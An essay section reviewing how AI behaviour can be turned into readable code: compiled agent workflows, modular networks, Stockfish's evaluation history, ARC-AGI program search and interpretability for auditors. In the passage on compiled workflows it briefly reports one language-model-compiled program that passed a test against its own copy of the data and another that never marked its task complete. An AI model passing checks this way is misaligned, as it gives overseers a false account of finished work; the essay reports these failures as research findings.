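A preference for simplicity helps, but it can also mislead. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines learned, more readable stand-ins for MLP blocks. In a toy model with a known mechanism, the stand-ins matched the model's outputs but turned a calculation with several steps into a sum of single steps. An auditor who read the simpler version would predict the outputs correctly but misunderstand how the model computed them.

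Harder tests can rule out some of the alternatives. One commenter on Drori's post pointed out that a search can choose removals whose errors cancel when it removes everything outside a circuit at once. They suggested removing random or deliberately difficult subsets instead, so that a circuit can't depend on one particular combination. Drori found that holding the model's layer normalisation fixed made the circuits larger, because small circuits had been using it to amplify weak signals. The change improved performance on same-gender prompts in one model and worsened it in another.

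Code has a practical advantage here, because engineers can run two candidate programs on millions of sentences, find where their outputs differ, and check what the original head does in those cases. A few sentences about two men or two women would have distinguished between Drori's rules. If two programs give the same output on all the text the system will process, either can replace the head. The choice still matters if people want to use the program to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar text.

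## Turning an AI agent's repeated work into code

The same idea applies to tasks that an AI agent keeps repeating. For example, an agent that moves someone's alarm before every public holiday works out the procedure from scratch each time. It reads the clock app's documentation, finds the right alarm, changes it and checks the result. A compiled workflow stores that procedure as a program instead.

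Turning an agent's repeated work into code makes the system's procedure explicit, but the model's internals remain as opaque as before because none of its weights are translated. Where the workflow still calls a model, a reader can see the question but not how the model arrives at its answer. Success is simpler to test than it was for attention heads, because the test depends only on the result, such as whether the alarm is set for the right time.

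Much of what an agent does on a familiar task seems avoidable. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) examined 14,128 calls that agents made across 56 recurring scenarios in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. In the median scenario, about 51% of the calls either looked up documentation or exactly repeated an earlier call. Some of the repeats may have been sensible checks after a change, so the avoidable share could be lower.

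### From records of past runs to a program

TraceCompiler works from traces, which are records of an agent's requests, tool calls and arguments. It groups traces of similar requests and does not compile a group with fewer than three separate runs. A language model does most of the analysis, following a long set of written instructions.

In one of El Yadouni and Li's examples, the agent asks somebody for money on the payment app Venmo. It made 34 calls over three runs, and the compiler treated them like this:

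| What the agent did | What the compiler does with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an app's documentation | Drops it | No later call uses a value from it |
| Logged in with the wrong password, then the right one | Keeps the last attempt | The first was a failed try at the same step |
| Opened pages 0, 1 and 2 of the friend list | Writes a loop | Only the page number changed |
| Logged in, then requested money | Fixes the order | The request needs the token from the login |
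| Searched Venmo friends in two runs and phone contacts in the third | Leaves the choice to a model | The traces don't show why the agent chose either |

Fixing the order is the hardest part. An agent often makes two unrelated calls in a row simply because it does one thing at a time, so the order of events is weak evidence that the second call needed the first. TraceCompiler makes call $b$ wait for call $a$ only if both of these hold:

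1. An argument of $b$ contains a value that the compiler can trace to the output of $a$.
2. The value could not have come from anywhere else, such as the user's request, a default setting or another earlier call.

The money request contains an access token that only the login could have produced, so the login has to come first. The compiler inferred this by elimination, because the traces recorded the arguments of each call but not the outputs. It could not do the same for the recipient's email address, because the traces left out the user's original request, which might have contained the address. The compiler therefore marked the address's link to an earlier call as suspected and did not use it to determine the order.

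In simplified form, the resulting program is:

```
token = log_in(account)
email = look_up(name)                  # a model chooses: Venmo friends or phone contacts
request_money(token, email, amount)
```

It needs 11 calls for the three requests instead of 34, provided that the user is already logged in.

El Yadouni and Li also tested a simplified version of the dependency rule, which ran without a language model, on computer-generated travel conversations with 15,775 known dependencies. It found 94.3% of them, and 92.8% of the dependencies it reported were real. Assuming that every call depends on the one just before it gave a precision of only 58.4%. But the simplified rule usually left about eight candidates for the source of a value and then picked the most recent. Picking one at random instead cut precision to 40.3%. The test is therefore good evidence that tracking values works better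 than tracking order, but weak evidence for the elimination step.

### Testing on withheld cases

El Yadouni and Li tested the Venmo workflow by withholding each of the three requests in turn. The workflow could look up the recipient only in ways that the agent had used for the other two. It passed 15 of the benchmark's 21 checks on the final state of the apps. It passed all seven checks for two of the requests but only one for the third, because the recipient wasn't among the user's Venmo friends and neither of the other runs had searched the phone contacts. The workflow escalated that request without asking anybody for money.

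That is the right way to fail, but the test covers one task and three requests. TraceCompiler also has no software for running its workflows, so El Yadouni and Li converted this one into app calls by hand. They wrote the rules that read each request and replaced the model's choice of address book, so the 15 passes partly reflect their own code.

Running the workflow also corrected a mistake in their analysis. They had claimed that the workflow needed both ways of finding a recipient, but searching the phone contacts would have worked for all three requests. A trace records only the route an agent took, so it doesn't show whether another route would have worked.

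They tried to compile only one other task, involving a to-do list of songs and a Spotify playlist. The traces combined adding and removing a song into a single type of action, so the compiler could not determine which the user wanted and rejected the task without producing a program. El Yadouni and Li argue that leaving this choice to a model at runtime would be unacceptable, since that model would have less evidence than the compiler had. The same argument seems to apply to the Venmo recipient, yet their design lets a model choose it. They do recommend human approval for irreversible actions.

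### Which steps still need a model

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, sort steps by the range of values each can produce. An `EXECUTE` step is ordinary code. A `DECIDE` step asks a model to choose from a list of options, give a score or estimate a probability. If the model picks an option that isn't on the list, the run fails. A `GENERATE` step lets a model write freely, for example to draft a message, but this text can never determine which step runs next.

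Their compiler is itself a language-model agent. It reads the traces, writes a program, runs it in a copy of AppWorld that contains only the traced cases, and repairs it until the results match. The researchers compiled three types of task from 46 traces and tested each on ten withheld cases.

| Task | Model calls per run | Workflow solved | Agent solved | Runs needed to repay the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
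| Remove songs released before or after a given year | 0 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 31 |
| Follow artists in a genre with enough followers | 1 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 50 |
| Move one alarm and disable the others | 2 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 41 |

The workflow's median run cost 98 times less than the agent's and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. Most of the saving came from not rereading a long history. The workflow sent a model 452 tokens per run on average, while the agent sent 90,021. Using a large general model for the decisions instead of a cheap specialised one raised the workflow's cost sevenfold, but it was still a twentieth of the agent's.

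Only the song task became fully deterministic. Code can read "before 2021" directly from the request, but a genre has to match one of Spotify's labels, so the artist workflow uses a model to choose one. When García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled the same song traces twice more, however, both new programs used a model to interpret the comparison, so neither was fully deterministic. All three song programs solved every test case.

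The withheld cases had new users, dates and databases, but all their instructions had already appeared in a trace. The perfect score is therefore evidence that the workflows can handle new data, but little evidence of how they handle new wording. With only 30 cases, it is also consistent with a true success rate of about 90%.

Some early compilations failed in ways that would be easy to miss. One program built its own copy of the artists in the traces, then passed a test against that copy. Another made all the right changes but never marked the task as complete. The researchers fixed both problems by adding general rules to the compiler's instructions before running the reported experiments.

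### How much one run reveals

With a single trace, the artist workflow still solved all ten test cases, but the alarm workflow solved four and the song workflow two. Those traces included only one direction for moving an alarm and one way of comparing years, so the compiler treated both as fixed. With three traces, every workflow again solved all ten.

Compiling without a trace works badly. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a compiler that received only the request and a "skill", a set of written instructions for that kind of task. On 32 of 84 tasks, a compiled program visibly failed and the agent had to recover. On another ten, a program returned a wrong answer without raising an error. Including compilation, the method used 24% more tokens per task than letting the agent follow the instructions directly.

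After one recorded run, the SkillCache system scored about as well as the original runs on 87 tasks while using 81% fewer tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8. These figures come from repeating the recorded request, which is an easier test than a new request, but the savings also persisted under controlled changes.

A successful run can contain a mistake that doesn't affect the result. *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that called for comparing percentage growth, but the agent compared totals. Both methods gave the same answer in that case, so the benchmark accepted the answer. When the researchers turned the run into written guidance for later runs, the guidance kept the mistake. Accuracy on that type of request was 67%, compared with 87% for an agent without guidance.

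Sabouri and colleagues also had a coding agent write programs for 12 types of data-analysis request. Programs based on one run alone solved the original case but failed on some new ones. When the agent also received the request's template, with blanks for the parts that vary, its programs solved all 108 new cases. They conclude that correctness came from the template and the planning instructions, while the run mainly made the programs more efficient. Users rarely write such templates, so in ordinary use the system would have to infer what varies from several runs.

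A program can also run to the end without completing the task. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes one that filled in a new contact on a phone and pressed "Save", but created no contact. PreAct therefore runs each new program again from a clean start and keeps it only if the benchmark confirms that the task is done.

With this check, agents solved an average of 1.2 more of 15 phone tasks and 0.2 more of six desktop tasks on the second attempt than on the first. Without it, they solved 1.4 fewer phone tasks and 2.4 fewer desktop tasks, because faulty programs had accumulated. The check would be hard to use outside a benchmark, since repeating a task could charge a card twice, and most real tasks have no automatic way to confirm success.

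### Starting from a written specification

Compilation can also start from a workflow that a person specifies, instead of from traces. In *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a language model implements such a workflow by writing functions of 20 to 50 lines inside templates that engineers have tested. Every program has to pass a security scan, syntax and type checks, a trial run in a sandbox and a comparison with known correct answers. If it fails, the model tries again with the error message.

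The first experiment used 400 problems in which a system has to choose the right function for a request and fill in its arguments. The compiled programs solved 384 of them (96%) with no model calls at runtime. The other 16 failed the comparison with known answers, so they would not have reached users. The programs always produced the same output when given the same input, while direct calls to a model did so 95% of the time. This consistency doesn't show that the programs are accurate, because a program with a wrong rule repeats the same error every time. The comparison with known answers can catch such an error only if the test cases expose it.

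The second experiment covered 5,680 invoices with messy text and varied layouts. Code without a model extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. A program that ran the steps in a fixed order and called a model to extract each field got 80.0%, the same as giving the whole job to the model. The program did better on the individual lines of the invoices, with 80.4% correct against 74.5%. Its median time per invoice was 2.7 seconds, against 6.3 for the model alone, but retries on about a tenth of the invoices raised its mean to 10.3 seconds.

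Trooskens and colleagues also show a program that decides whether an insurer should cover a type of diabetes and weight-loss drug. A model reads the patient's notes and extracts a few facts, and then code applies this rule:

```
if has_type_2_diabetes: approve
elif bmi >= 30 and earlier_treatment_failed: approve
else: deny
```

Anybody can read the rule, but if the model wrongly records that the patient has diabetes, the code will approve the claim. The program sends a case to a person if the patient's A1C, a measure of blood sugar, is implausible, but the decision doesn't depend on the A1C. The specification instead requires a check that the body mass index is between 10 and 100. The main program doesn't contain this check, so if it exists, it must be inside the extraction step.

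### Who holds control

Most coding agents are models that call code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compares Codex CLI, OpenCode and a small research agent called Ark. In all three, ordinary code runs a `while` loop, but the model chooses the next tool on every pass. Saving past work as code doesn't necessarily change this. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) turns successful traces into Python functions and keeps those that pass tests on held-out tasks, but an agent still decides when to call them.

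*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary code should control the loops and branches whenever a task has a known structure. Suppose the task is to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. If a model controls the steps, it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early, and such errors have more chances to build up in longer tasks. Code can instead use a `for` loop to go through all eight pages, leaving the model to write only the summaries.

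| System | What chooses the next step | What the model still does |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, OpenCode and Ark | The model | Picks every tool call |
| SKILL-DISCO | The model | Picks when to use the saved functions |
| SkillCache | Code, until a step needs the model | Supplies inputs and judgments, and takes over failed steps |
| PreAct | Code, until the screen looks wrong | Nothing during a successful replay |
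| TraceCompiler | Code | Makes the choices that the traces left open |
| Typed workflows | Code | Answers bounded questions and writes free text |
| Compiled AI | Code | Extracts information in a fixed format |
| LLM-as-Code | Code | Works freely inside each call |

Programs that control an agent differ in how much they leave to the model. In the design by Qi and colleagues, a program can prompt the model to choose the next stage and then branch on its answer, and the model can use any tool it needs within each call. The code can guarantee that a required check runs or that a loop stops after a set number of steps, but the model may still make the most important choice. The programs of García-Carrasco and colleagues restrict the model more, because they list the possible answers to a choice and the route that follows each one.

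Qi and colleagues report that a computer-using agent built this way succeeded on 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps, while the underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 72.1% alone with up to 100 steps. The comparison covers three categories of the OSWorld benchmark (tasks in the Chrome browser, in the operating system and across several applications), but they don't give the number of tasks. They took the 72.1% from a public leaderboard rather than testing one agent with only its control flow changed, so other parts of their design may explain some of the gain. They also wrote the control code themselves, so the result supports using code to control an agent, but not compiling an agent's traces into that code. They accept that a model may be the better choice for exploratory work with no known structure.

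### Requests that the code doesn't cover

Before running a compiled workflow, a system has to check whether it fits the new request. TraceCompiler's design uses a workflow only if the request closely resembles ones it has already compiled, and otherwise passes the request to the ordinary agent. A missed match leads to one agent run that the workflow could have replaced, while a false match can run the wrong procedure. El Yadouni and Li haven't tested this step, and García-Carrasco and colleagues haven't built their version of it.

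Li's results suggest that false matches are a problem. PreAct built a library of programs from six desktop tasks, then tried 30 new ones. It solved 56% of them on average over three attempts, compared with about 67% in a single attempt without the library. In one case it retrieved a program for the Chrome browser for a task in the email program Thunderbird, because both descriptions contained the words "open" and "message".

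Other failures appear only once the program is running. PreAct checks the screen before every action and, if something looks wrong, lets the full agent continue from there. In SkillCache, if a program fails twice, the model does only that step and the rest of the plan stays in code. Ni and colleagues compare this to a just-in-time compiler, which runs fast specialised code until one of its assumptions fails and then returns to the slower general version.

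The programs that Sabouri and colleagues tested can use the model for just one question. For instance, a stored table might link "Los Angeles" to the right sheet of a workbook. If a user writes an abbreviation that isn't in the table, the program calls a model to choose among the existing sheets, then continues running. In their experiments, stored values replaced the model in 37 of 49 such lookups.

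If a program can fall back to a general agent, people can conclude less from reading its code. The agent can still do whatever its permissions allow, so an auditor who has checked every line has covered only the requests that the program handles without the agent. Stopping or asking a person avoids this problem but leaves some work unfinished. El Yadouni and Li acknowledge that they use "escalate" for three things: passing the request to the general agent, refusing to compile a workflow, and ending a run without requesting money. Only the first gives a model control of the user's account.

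None of these fallbacks helps if the system doesn't detect the error, as with the ten silent errors that Ni and colleagues found. Compiling can also create new silent errors. An ordinary agent that reads an app's documentation on every run can adapt when the app changes. A compiled workflow skips that reading to save time, so after an update it might keep making calls that succeed but no longer do what the user wants. TraceCompiler cannot detect such a change.

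## How much must stay learned, and what that costs in performance

The compiled workflow for following artists called a model only once per run, to match the user's wording to one of Spotify's genre labels. But if the model picks the wrong label, the user ends up following the wrong artists, even when the rest of the code works correctly.

### Four meanings of "thin"

People who favour the full proposal want the learned layer to be thin, which could mean that it has few parameters, makes few decisions, conveys little information with each decision, or has little influence on the outcome.

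Information has a standard definition. If the layer chooses among $K$ options and picks option $k$ with probability $p_k$, each choice carries on average

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k \;\le\; \log_2 K$$

bits. A choice among 16 tools carries at most four bits. A summary of 300 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, could carry up to about 4,700. Influence has no standard definition, but a reasonable test is how much worse the result gets if the layer makes the worst choice open to it while everything else works as intended.

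| Learned part | Parameters | Decisions | Information in each | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that summarises eight web pages inside a fixed loop | Very many | Eight | Up to thousands of bits | Changes the text, but not which pages the program reads |
| Model that extracts facts for the insurance rule | Very many | A few per claim | A few bits | Can settle the claim |
| Hypothetical router that pays an invoice or holds it for review | 100 | One per invoice | At most one bit | Settles whether money leaves the account |

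The router in the last row is a hard case for the proposal. It could be just a weighted sum of 100 numbers, and both of the programs it chooses between could be short and free of bugs. Very little of the system would then be learned, but the system still couldn't be more reliable than the router. The code limits the damage because the router can only pay or hold, but that is reassuring only if paying the wrong invoice is tolerable.

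Averages make the learned part of such a router look even smaller. If the router pays 99% of invoices, each decision carries about 0.08 bits on average, yet the remaining 1% may be the fraudulent invoices it exists to catch. Parameter counts can also mislead. If the 100 numbers come from a language model that has read the invoice, the learned part includes that model too.

### A flower recogniser built from parts

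Segerie and Gédéon measured how performance changed when they split one small learned task into parts that people had chosen. The task was to recognise a category of photographs, mostly of daisies. In their ontology, here a diagram of how parts make up a whole, petals and a central disk form a flower head, and the flower head, leaves and stem form the flower.

Researchers cut photographs into segments with an automatic tool, then sorted the segments by hand because the AI models they tried for this were too unreliable. For each basic part, they trained a tiny network on segments shown alone against a black background. Other small networks combined the results.

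| Network | Parameters of its own | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flower head, from the petal and disk detectors | 25 | 85% |
| Leaf detector | 960 | About 90% |
| Stem detector | 960 | About 90% |
| Whole flower, from all the parts | 25 | 76% |
| Ordinary network, for comparison | 1,000 | 92% |

Half of the test pictures showed the flower, so guessing would score 50%. The version built from parts made three times as many errors as the ordinary network and had about twice as many parameters, even without counting the petal and disk detectors. Some of the gap in errors may arise because it ignores clues outside the ontology. An ordinary network can learn that daisies tend to have grass behind them, which raises its score on this test without helping it recognise the flower itself.

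Segerie and Gédéon swapped the petal detector for another, trained from a different random start on slightly different data, and accuracy did not noticeably fall. Both detectors had learned the same task, so the rest of the system could use either. Such swaps are much harder to arrange in a transformer, where training determines the format of the information passed between parts. Checking the parts separately also helped to locate mistakes. On one picture, the petal detector worked and the disk detector didn't, which showed that the disk detector needed repair.

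This is stronger evidence for modular networks than for code, because although the diagram is explicit, every detector and combining layer is still learned. The network at the top has only 25 parameters, but it is learned too, and it gives the final answer on every picture.

The ontology may also be hard to extend. In another trial, Segerie and Gédéon had Claude revise an ontology to fit one training image after another. Some results were sensible. For example, a construction company's details and safety warnings made up a posted sign, which was part of a temporary fence. But the ontology grew in proportion to the number of images. They suggest having Claude reorganise it periodically, which might work. If it didn't, the ontology would end up closer to a catalogue of the training images than to a general description of what things look like.

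### Whether a readable program exists

Some critics think that this kind of growth is unavoidable. One objection to the 2023 plan, in which a language model writes a readable program to replace itself, was that all known intelligent behaviour comes from large masses of optimised computation, in brains or trained networks, and none from expert systems. The details of that computation might make sense only at a very general level, for instance as approximate statistical inference over an enormous dataset, a description that could be true without being useful to an auditor.

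Segerie and Gédéon answer partly with examples. IBM's Watson, which they class as an expert system, beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, after about 15 people had worked on it for about five years. They also cite the question-answering engine Wolfram Alpha and the grammar checker LanguageTool. These systems are all fairly narrow, though, and Segerie and Gédéon accept that people have not mastered Go or general image recognition without deep learning.

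They also estimate how long a complete program might be. Somebody who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would know about ten million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, about the size they give for Apple's macOS. But it is disputed whether ten lines are enough for a concept, and they trained a network to recognise petals instead of writing code. Even a program of that length would take about 13 years to read at one line per second, eight hours every weekday.

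A more encouraging example is teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. Researchers spent two hours writing a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's attempts, but the result was less elegant than a backflip learned from about 900 human judgments. In a later system, Eureka, a language model wrote reward functions that were short and beat those written by human experts. So a task that looks unsuited to code may only have needed a better programmer. However, Eureka's code only scores the movements, which a network still has to learn.

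A subtler objection is that some rules may work for no reason anyone can state. Playing chess at the highest level probably means giving credit for odd-looking features of a position simply because positions with those features tend to win. The 2023 plan's author replied that this is acceptable as long as people can understand the feature itself. People often give each other such advice, for example to start a maze from the end, and every chain of "why" questions stops somewhere. For safety, it might even be enough to see that a rule isn't doing anything dangerous, without knowing why it helps.

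A single rule seems easy to understand when it is written as code, but this advantage weakens as rules accumulate. The rules in Friedman and colleagues' 300-line sorting program were easy to follow one at a time, but the program's behavior depended on how they combined. Ten million intelligible heuristics could be as hard to follow as the network they came from.

Both sides also appeal to the brain. Those who expect intelligence to be modular point to structures such as the substantia nigra, which does a particular job and sits in roughly the same place in everybody, and even across species. Their opponents answer that such structures are ancient and common in animals that aren't very clever, while cleverer animals have more cortex, which is less specialised and easier to repurpose. The modular side replies that cortex is less flexible than people imagine, because its long-range wiring is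 mostly in place before birth. But an artificial network's wiring is also fixed, and it can still learn very different functions by adjusting the strengths of its connections, so the comparison with the brain doesn't settle the question. Even the defender of modularity in this exchange wanted to build the modules out of ordinary learned matrices, joined by fixed, narrow connections, which would make a system easier to follow without turning much of it into code.

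Few optimists insist on removing everything learned. A chess program that combines coded search with a network for judging positions is easier to understand than a network that picks moves directly, and one that adds up scores for named features is easier still. One suggestion was to have language models write 1,000 small functions, each detecting a feature such as a pair of bishops or three pawns in front of the king, and to feed the results into the network that judges positions. That network could then presumably be smaller, though how much smaller would have to be tested.

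### What happened in chess engines

The public development of Stockfish, a chess engine, comes close to this experiment. The engine's search is ordinary code that tries a move, the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on, skipping lines that can't change its decision. It scores the position at the end of each line. Until August 2020, a hand-written function computed this score by combining chess concepts that experts had chosen and tuned. The project then added a neural network for the same job, trained on evaluations of millions of positions, as described in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*.

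The hand-written function was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network. Under the standard rating formula, a player with that lead should score about 81% of the points in a match.

Three years later, the developers deleted the hand-written function, which made up roughly a quarter of the code. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that the deletion lowered the engine's rating by about two Elo points in three tests of 100,000 games each. The developers had kept the function partly because they hoped its ideas would become inputs to the network or improve the search, but neither had happened. The engine was using it only to evaluate positions that one side had almost won, where speed mattered more than accuracy. Version 16.1 used a second, smaller network for those positions instead. Version 19, released in 2026, removed the small network too because it had played some positions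 poorly, according to Stockfish.

Both sides of the dispute could cite Stockfish, because its readable chess knowledge has gone but its readable search has stayed and is still improving. Version 18, from January 2026, has what the Stockfish project calls a heavily refined search, which corrects the network's judgments using patterns it finds as it searches.

People still choose some of what the network receives. Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. Both changes resemble feeding coded features into the network, and those releases were up to 46 and 44 Elo points stronger than their predecessors. But the developers' goal was strength, and training still determines how much each feature matters. The training data also depend on another network, because the developers used a model from the rival engine Leela to rescore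 hundreds of billions of positions.

Stockfish's network is thin in only one of the four senses. It returns very little information, just a single number for each position. But on the fastest hardware the engine can search more than 500 million positions per second, and its choice of move depends on a great many of these evaluations combined.

Going without a network is a less serious loss if the engine doesn't have to be the best. Segerie and Gédéon point out that Stockfish was already superhuman before it had one. Ben Krik, a member of a computer-chess forum, wrote in the thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* that Stockfish 16 with its network disabled still ranked among the top 14 or 15 engines. In fast games, it was 30 to 40 Elo points stronger than the last version from before the network, presumably because the search had improved. A fully hand-written engine would lose a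 championship but would be more than good enough to coach a human player. Companies that sell AI mostly have to compete with the strongest systems, as a championship entrant does, which is a problem for any method that reduces performance.

Chess also suits this division of labour unusually well because its rules are exact. Code can work out what position follows from each move and who has won a finished game. A program that drafts a letter or advises a patient can't search ahead in the same way.

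### What the bitter lesson implies

People often treat the history of chess engines as an example of the "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. He argued that search and learning, general methods that benefit from more computing power, have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of the task.

Segerie and Gédéon say their plan is compatible with the lesson. They read it as showing that compute and search are necessary, not that deep learning is, and they would use compute and search on a large scale to improve the code. Their summary leaves out learning, the other half of the lesson, which is harder to reconcile with their plan. In Stockfish, search alone was not enough to keep up, and the largest single gain described above came from replacing a hand-written function with a learned one.

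Still, the lesson is about where a system's knowledge should come from, and it doesn't imply that the knowledge has to stay in weights. It is an argument against writing rules by hand, but not against programs that a computer finds by search or that researchers extract from a trained network, since those don't depend on experts writing down what they know. The lesson is also a generalisation from past research, and it gives no estimate of how much performance a readable system would lose on a particular task.

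More computing power does not make a program readable. A search that rewards only performance can easily produce code as opaque as what MIPS produced when it skipped simplifying the weights. The search can also reward short programs, but the program it finds may then perform somewhat worse.

### Puzzles that have short rules

Readable programs should have the best chance of competing on problems that people designed around short rules, such as the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. All the rules use concepts that nearly everybody has, such as counting and movement.

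AlexNot, the program by Case and Danger, searches for a rule written as code. It scores programs higher if they are simple and make few errors, so one that only memorised the examples would score badly. Pattern-matchers built around the basic concepts guide an evolutionary search for better programs. AlexNot keeps a range of plausible programs instead of committing to one, and people can read all of its reasoning. A variant that searches for equations has rediscovered known laws in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy data.

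AlexNot scored 13.33% on the benchmark's public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. Case and Danger call that score on par with the top three in the 2025 contest, which is generous. The contest's organizer, ARC Prize, lists those scores as 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, on a different, private set of puzzles. But the contest entries cost about $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much as AlexNot.

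AlexNot also compares well with a small learned system. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on the newer ARC-AGI-2.

Large language models score far higher than both. On the public set that AlexNot used, Symbolica (2026) reported 79.03% for a language model that reasoned only in text, more than 65 percentage points above AlexNot. It reported 85.28% for an agent in which a language model writes and runs code.

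| System | Approach | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vakde's transformer | Small network trained from scratch | 7% | Unclear |
| AlexNot | Search for programs, no network | 13.33% | Public |
| NVARC, the 2025 winner | Neural network | 24.0% | Private |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | Both | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard |
| Language model in Symbolica's comparison | Reasoning in text only | 79.03% | Public |
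| Symbolica's agent | Language model that runs code | 85.28% | Public |

The combination with NVARC suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that the network misses, though the two scores may come from different puzzles.

AlexNot's low score is weak evidence that intelligence is irreducibly complicated, because ARC's designers gave every puzzle a short, readable solution. When AlexNot fails, the most likely reasons are that its search didn't reach the right program or that its building blocks couldn't express it. Large learned models are evidently much better at finding solutions.

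In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (October 2024) argued that deep learning was not enough and that writing programs automatically might supply what was missing. Code does seem to help. Symbolica's agent beat text-only reasoning by wider margins in two further comparisons, 70.27% to 59.81% and 49.58% to 28.15%. The advantage was smallest where the model was strongest, so code may add less to the score as models improve.

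Models also produce symbols without a separate program making them do so. In the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes on the state of each game and on what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's description of these notes. Marcus has argued for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade and calls the result vindicating, but adds that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. The notes don't make the learned part any smaller, because the network writes them, reads them and decides what to do next.

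How much has to stay learned depends a good deal on how often the task changes. Once a model has found the rule for one puzzle and written it as code, the code can, without the model, solve every further grid that follows the rule. A system that has to solve new puzzles needs the model, or something equally good at finding programs, every time the rule changes. The coding agent that Case and Danger propose assumes that new problems will increasingly be combinations of old ones, so that the language model has less to do as the library of functions grows. Nobody has built this agent, so we don't know how quickly the learned share would shrink, or whether it would level off while still large.

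## Whether code makes behaviour easier to understand and audit

A company might accept somewhat worse performance from a system that people could understand. But researchers use "interpretable" in at least three senses: that a person can read each part of a system, predict what the whole system will do, or answer a particular question about it, such as whether it deceives its users.

A made-up payments program shows how these come apart:

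```
def pay(amount):                 # the bank refuses transfers above 1,000
    while amount > 0:
        send(min(amount, 1000))
        amount = amount - 1000

def send(amount):
    transfer(amount)
    if amount > 1000: tell_manager(amount)
```

Each function is easy to read. `pay` splits up a payment because of the bank's limit, and `send` notifies the manager of large amounts. But `pay` never passes `send` a large amount, so a payment of 5,000 leaves the account as five transfers of 1,000 and the manager gets no message. A reader who checked the functions one at a time could describe both correctly and still wrongly tell the manager that the program reports large payments. The mistake is easy to spot in eight lines, but it would be much harder to spot if these were two of 2,000 functions that a language model had written at different times.

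Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton points out that the size of a model and the length of one calculation can differ enormously. A decision tree 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have about a million endings, but any one case passes through only 20 questions. An auditor could check a single disputed decision in a minute and still not know what the tree does overall. The same would be true of large compiled workflows with many branches.

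Lipton concludes that rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a long enough rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares supposedly readable models, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, meaning simple enough for a person to work through by hand.

Answering a particular question about a program can be much easier than predicting all of its behaviour. To find out whether the payments program can ever transfer more than 1,000 at once, a reader needs only the line with `min` in it, provided that nothing else calls `send`. Some interpretability researchers have adopted this narrower goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving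 particular problems directly. Auditors usually have particular questions too, so this kind of understanding probably matters most to them.

### How large the parts should be

The early forum scheme for rebuilding a network out of described parts faces a dilemma about how large the parts should be. Tiny parts can be described exactly, as in "this part outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1", and a system rebuilt from them would work as well as the original. But nobody could learn from a million such statements whether the system seeks power. With a description of a larger part, such as "this part predicts how the supervisor will react", a reader knows immediately where to look, but the description omits most of what the part does, so the rebuilt system would perform worse. People might even be unable to do the part's job by following its description.

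Extraction experiments have produced some programs that are too long to read and others that are inaccurate. Huang and colleagues' exact translation of one small network had 16 million lines. Hayes and colleagues' categories for attention heads, such as "syntactic", are meaningful to a reader, but the programs behind them get much of the attention wrong. Exact descriptions short enough to read have come mainly from networks that had learned a short algorithm.

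Programmers handle the dilemma by working in levels. They combine small functions into larger, named ones and then reason about the names. Sceptics on the forums doubted that this carries over to neural networks. They argued that someone can understand transistors, processors, compilers and the Python code that trains a network, and still not understand the trained network, although it consists of nothing else. Similarly, watching every logic gate in a computer would not stop a malicious program. On this view, the main problem is getting from understandable parts to an understandable whole, and cutting a system into more pieces makes that problem worse.

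The reply was that engineers don't have to combine parts arbitrarily. They routinely keep complicated systems understandable by letting the parts interact only through narrow, well-defined interfaces. This is a good reply for code that people design, but a weaker one for code that they extract from a network, because an extracted program inherits the way training happened to divide the work among its parts. Even the person who made the reply thought that equally powerful opaque systems might be much easier to build.

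Researchers also disagree about what the natural parts of a network are. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), a public debate between Segerie and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, Bushnaq compared studying neurons to studying a laptop's transistors and asking which ones belong to the web browser. He thought it would be better to map the transistors back to something like program code, which separates into routines that hardly affect each other. Bushnaq expects such a mapping to exist for neural networks because they work on data they haven't seen. He argues that a system that had merely fitted its training data with billions of free parameters would fail on new data, so the algorithm a network runs must in some sense be shorter than its weights. The argument is reasonable, but a short algorithm could still be very hard for people to follow.

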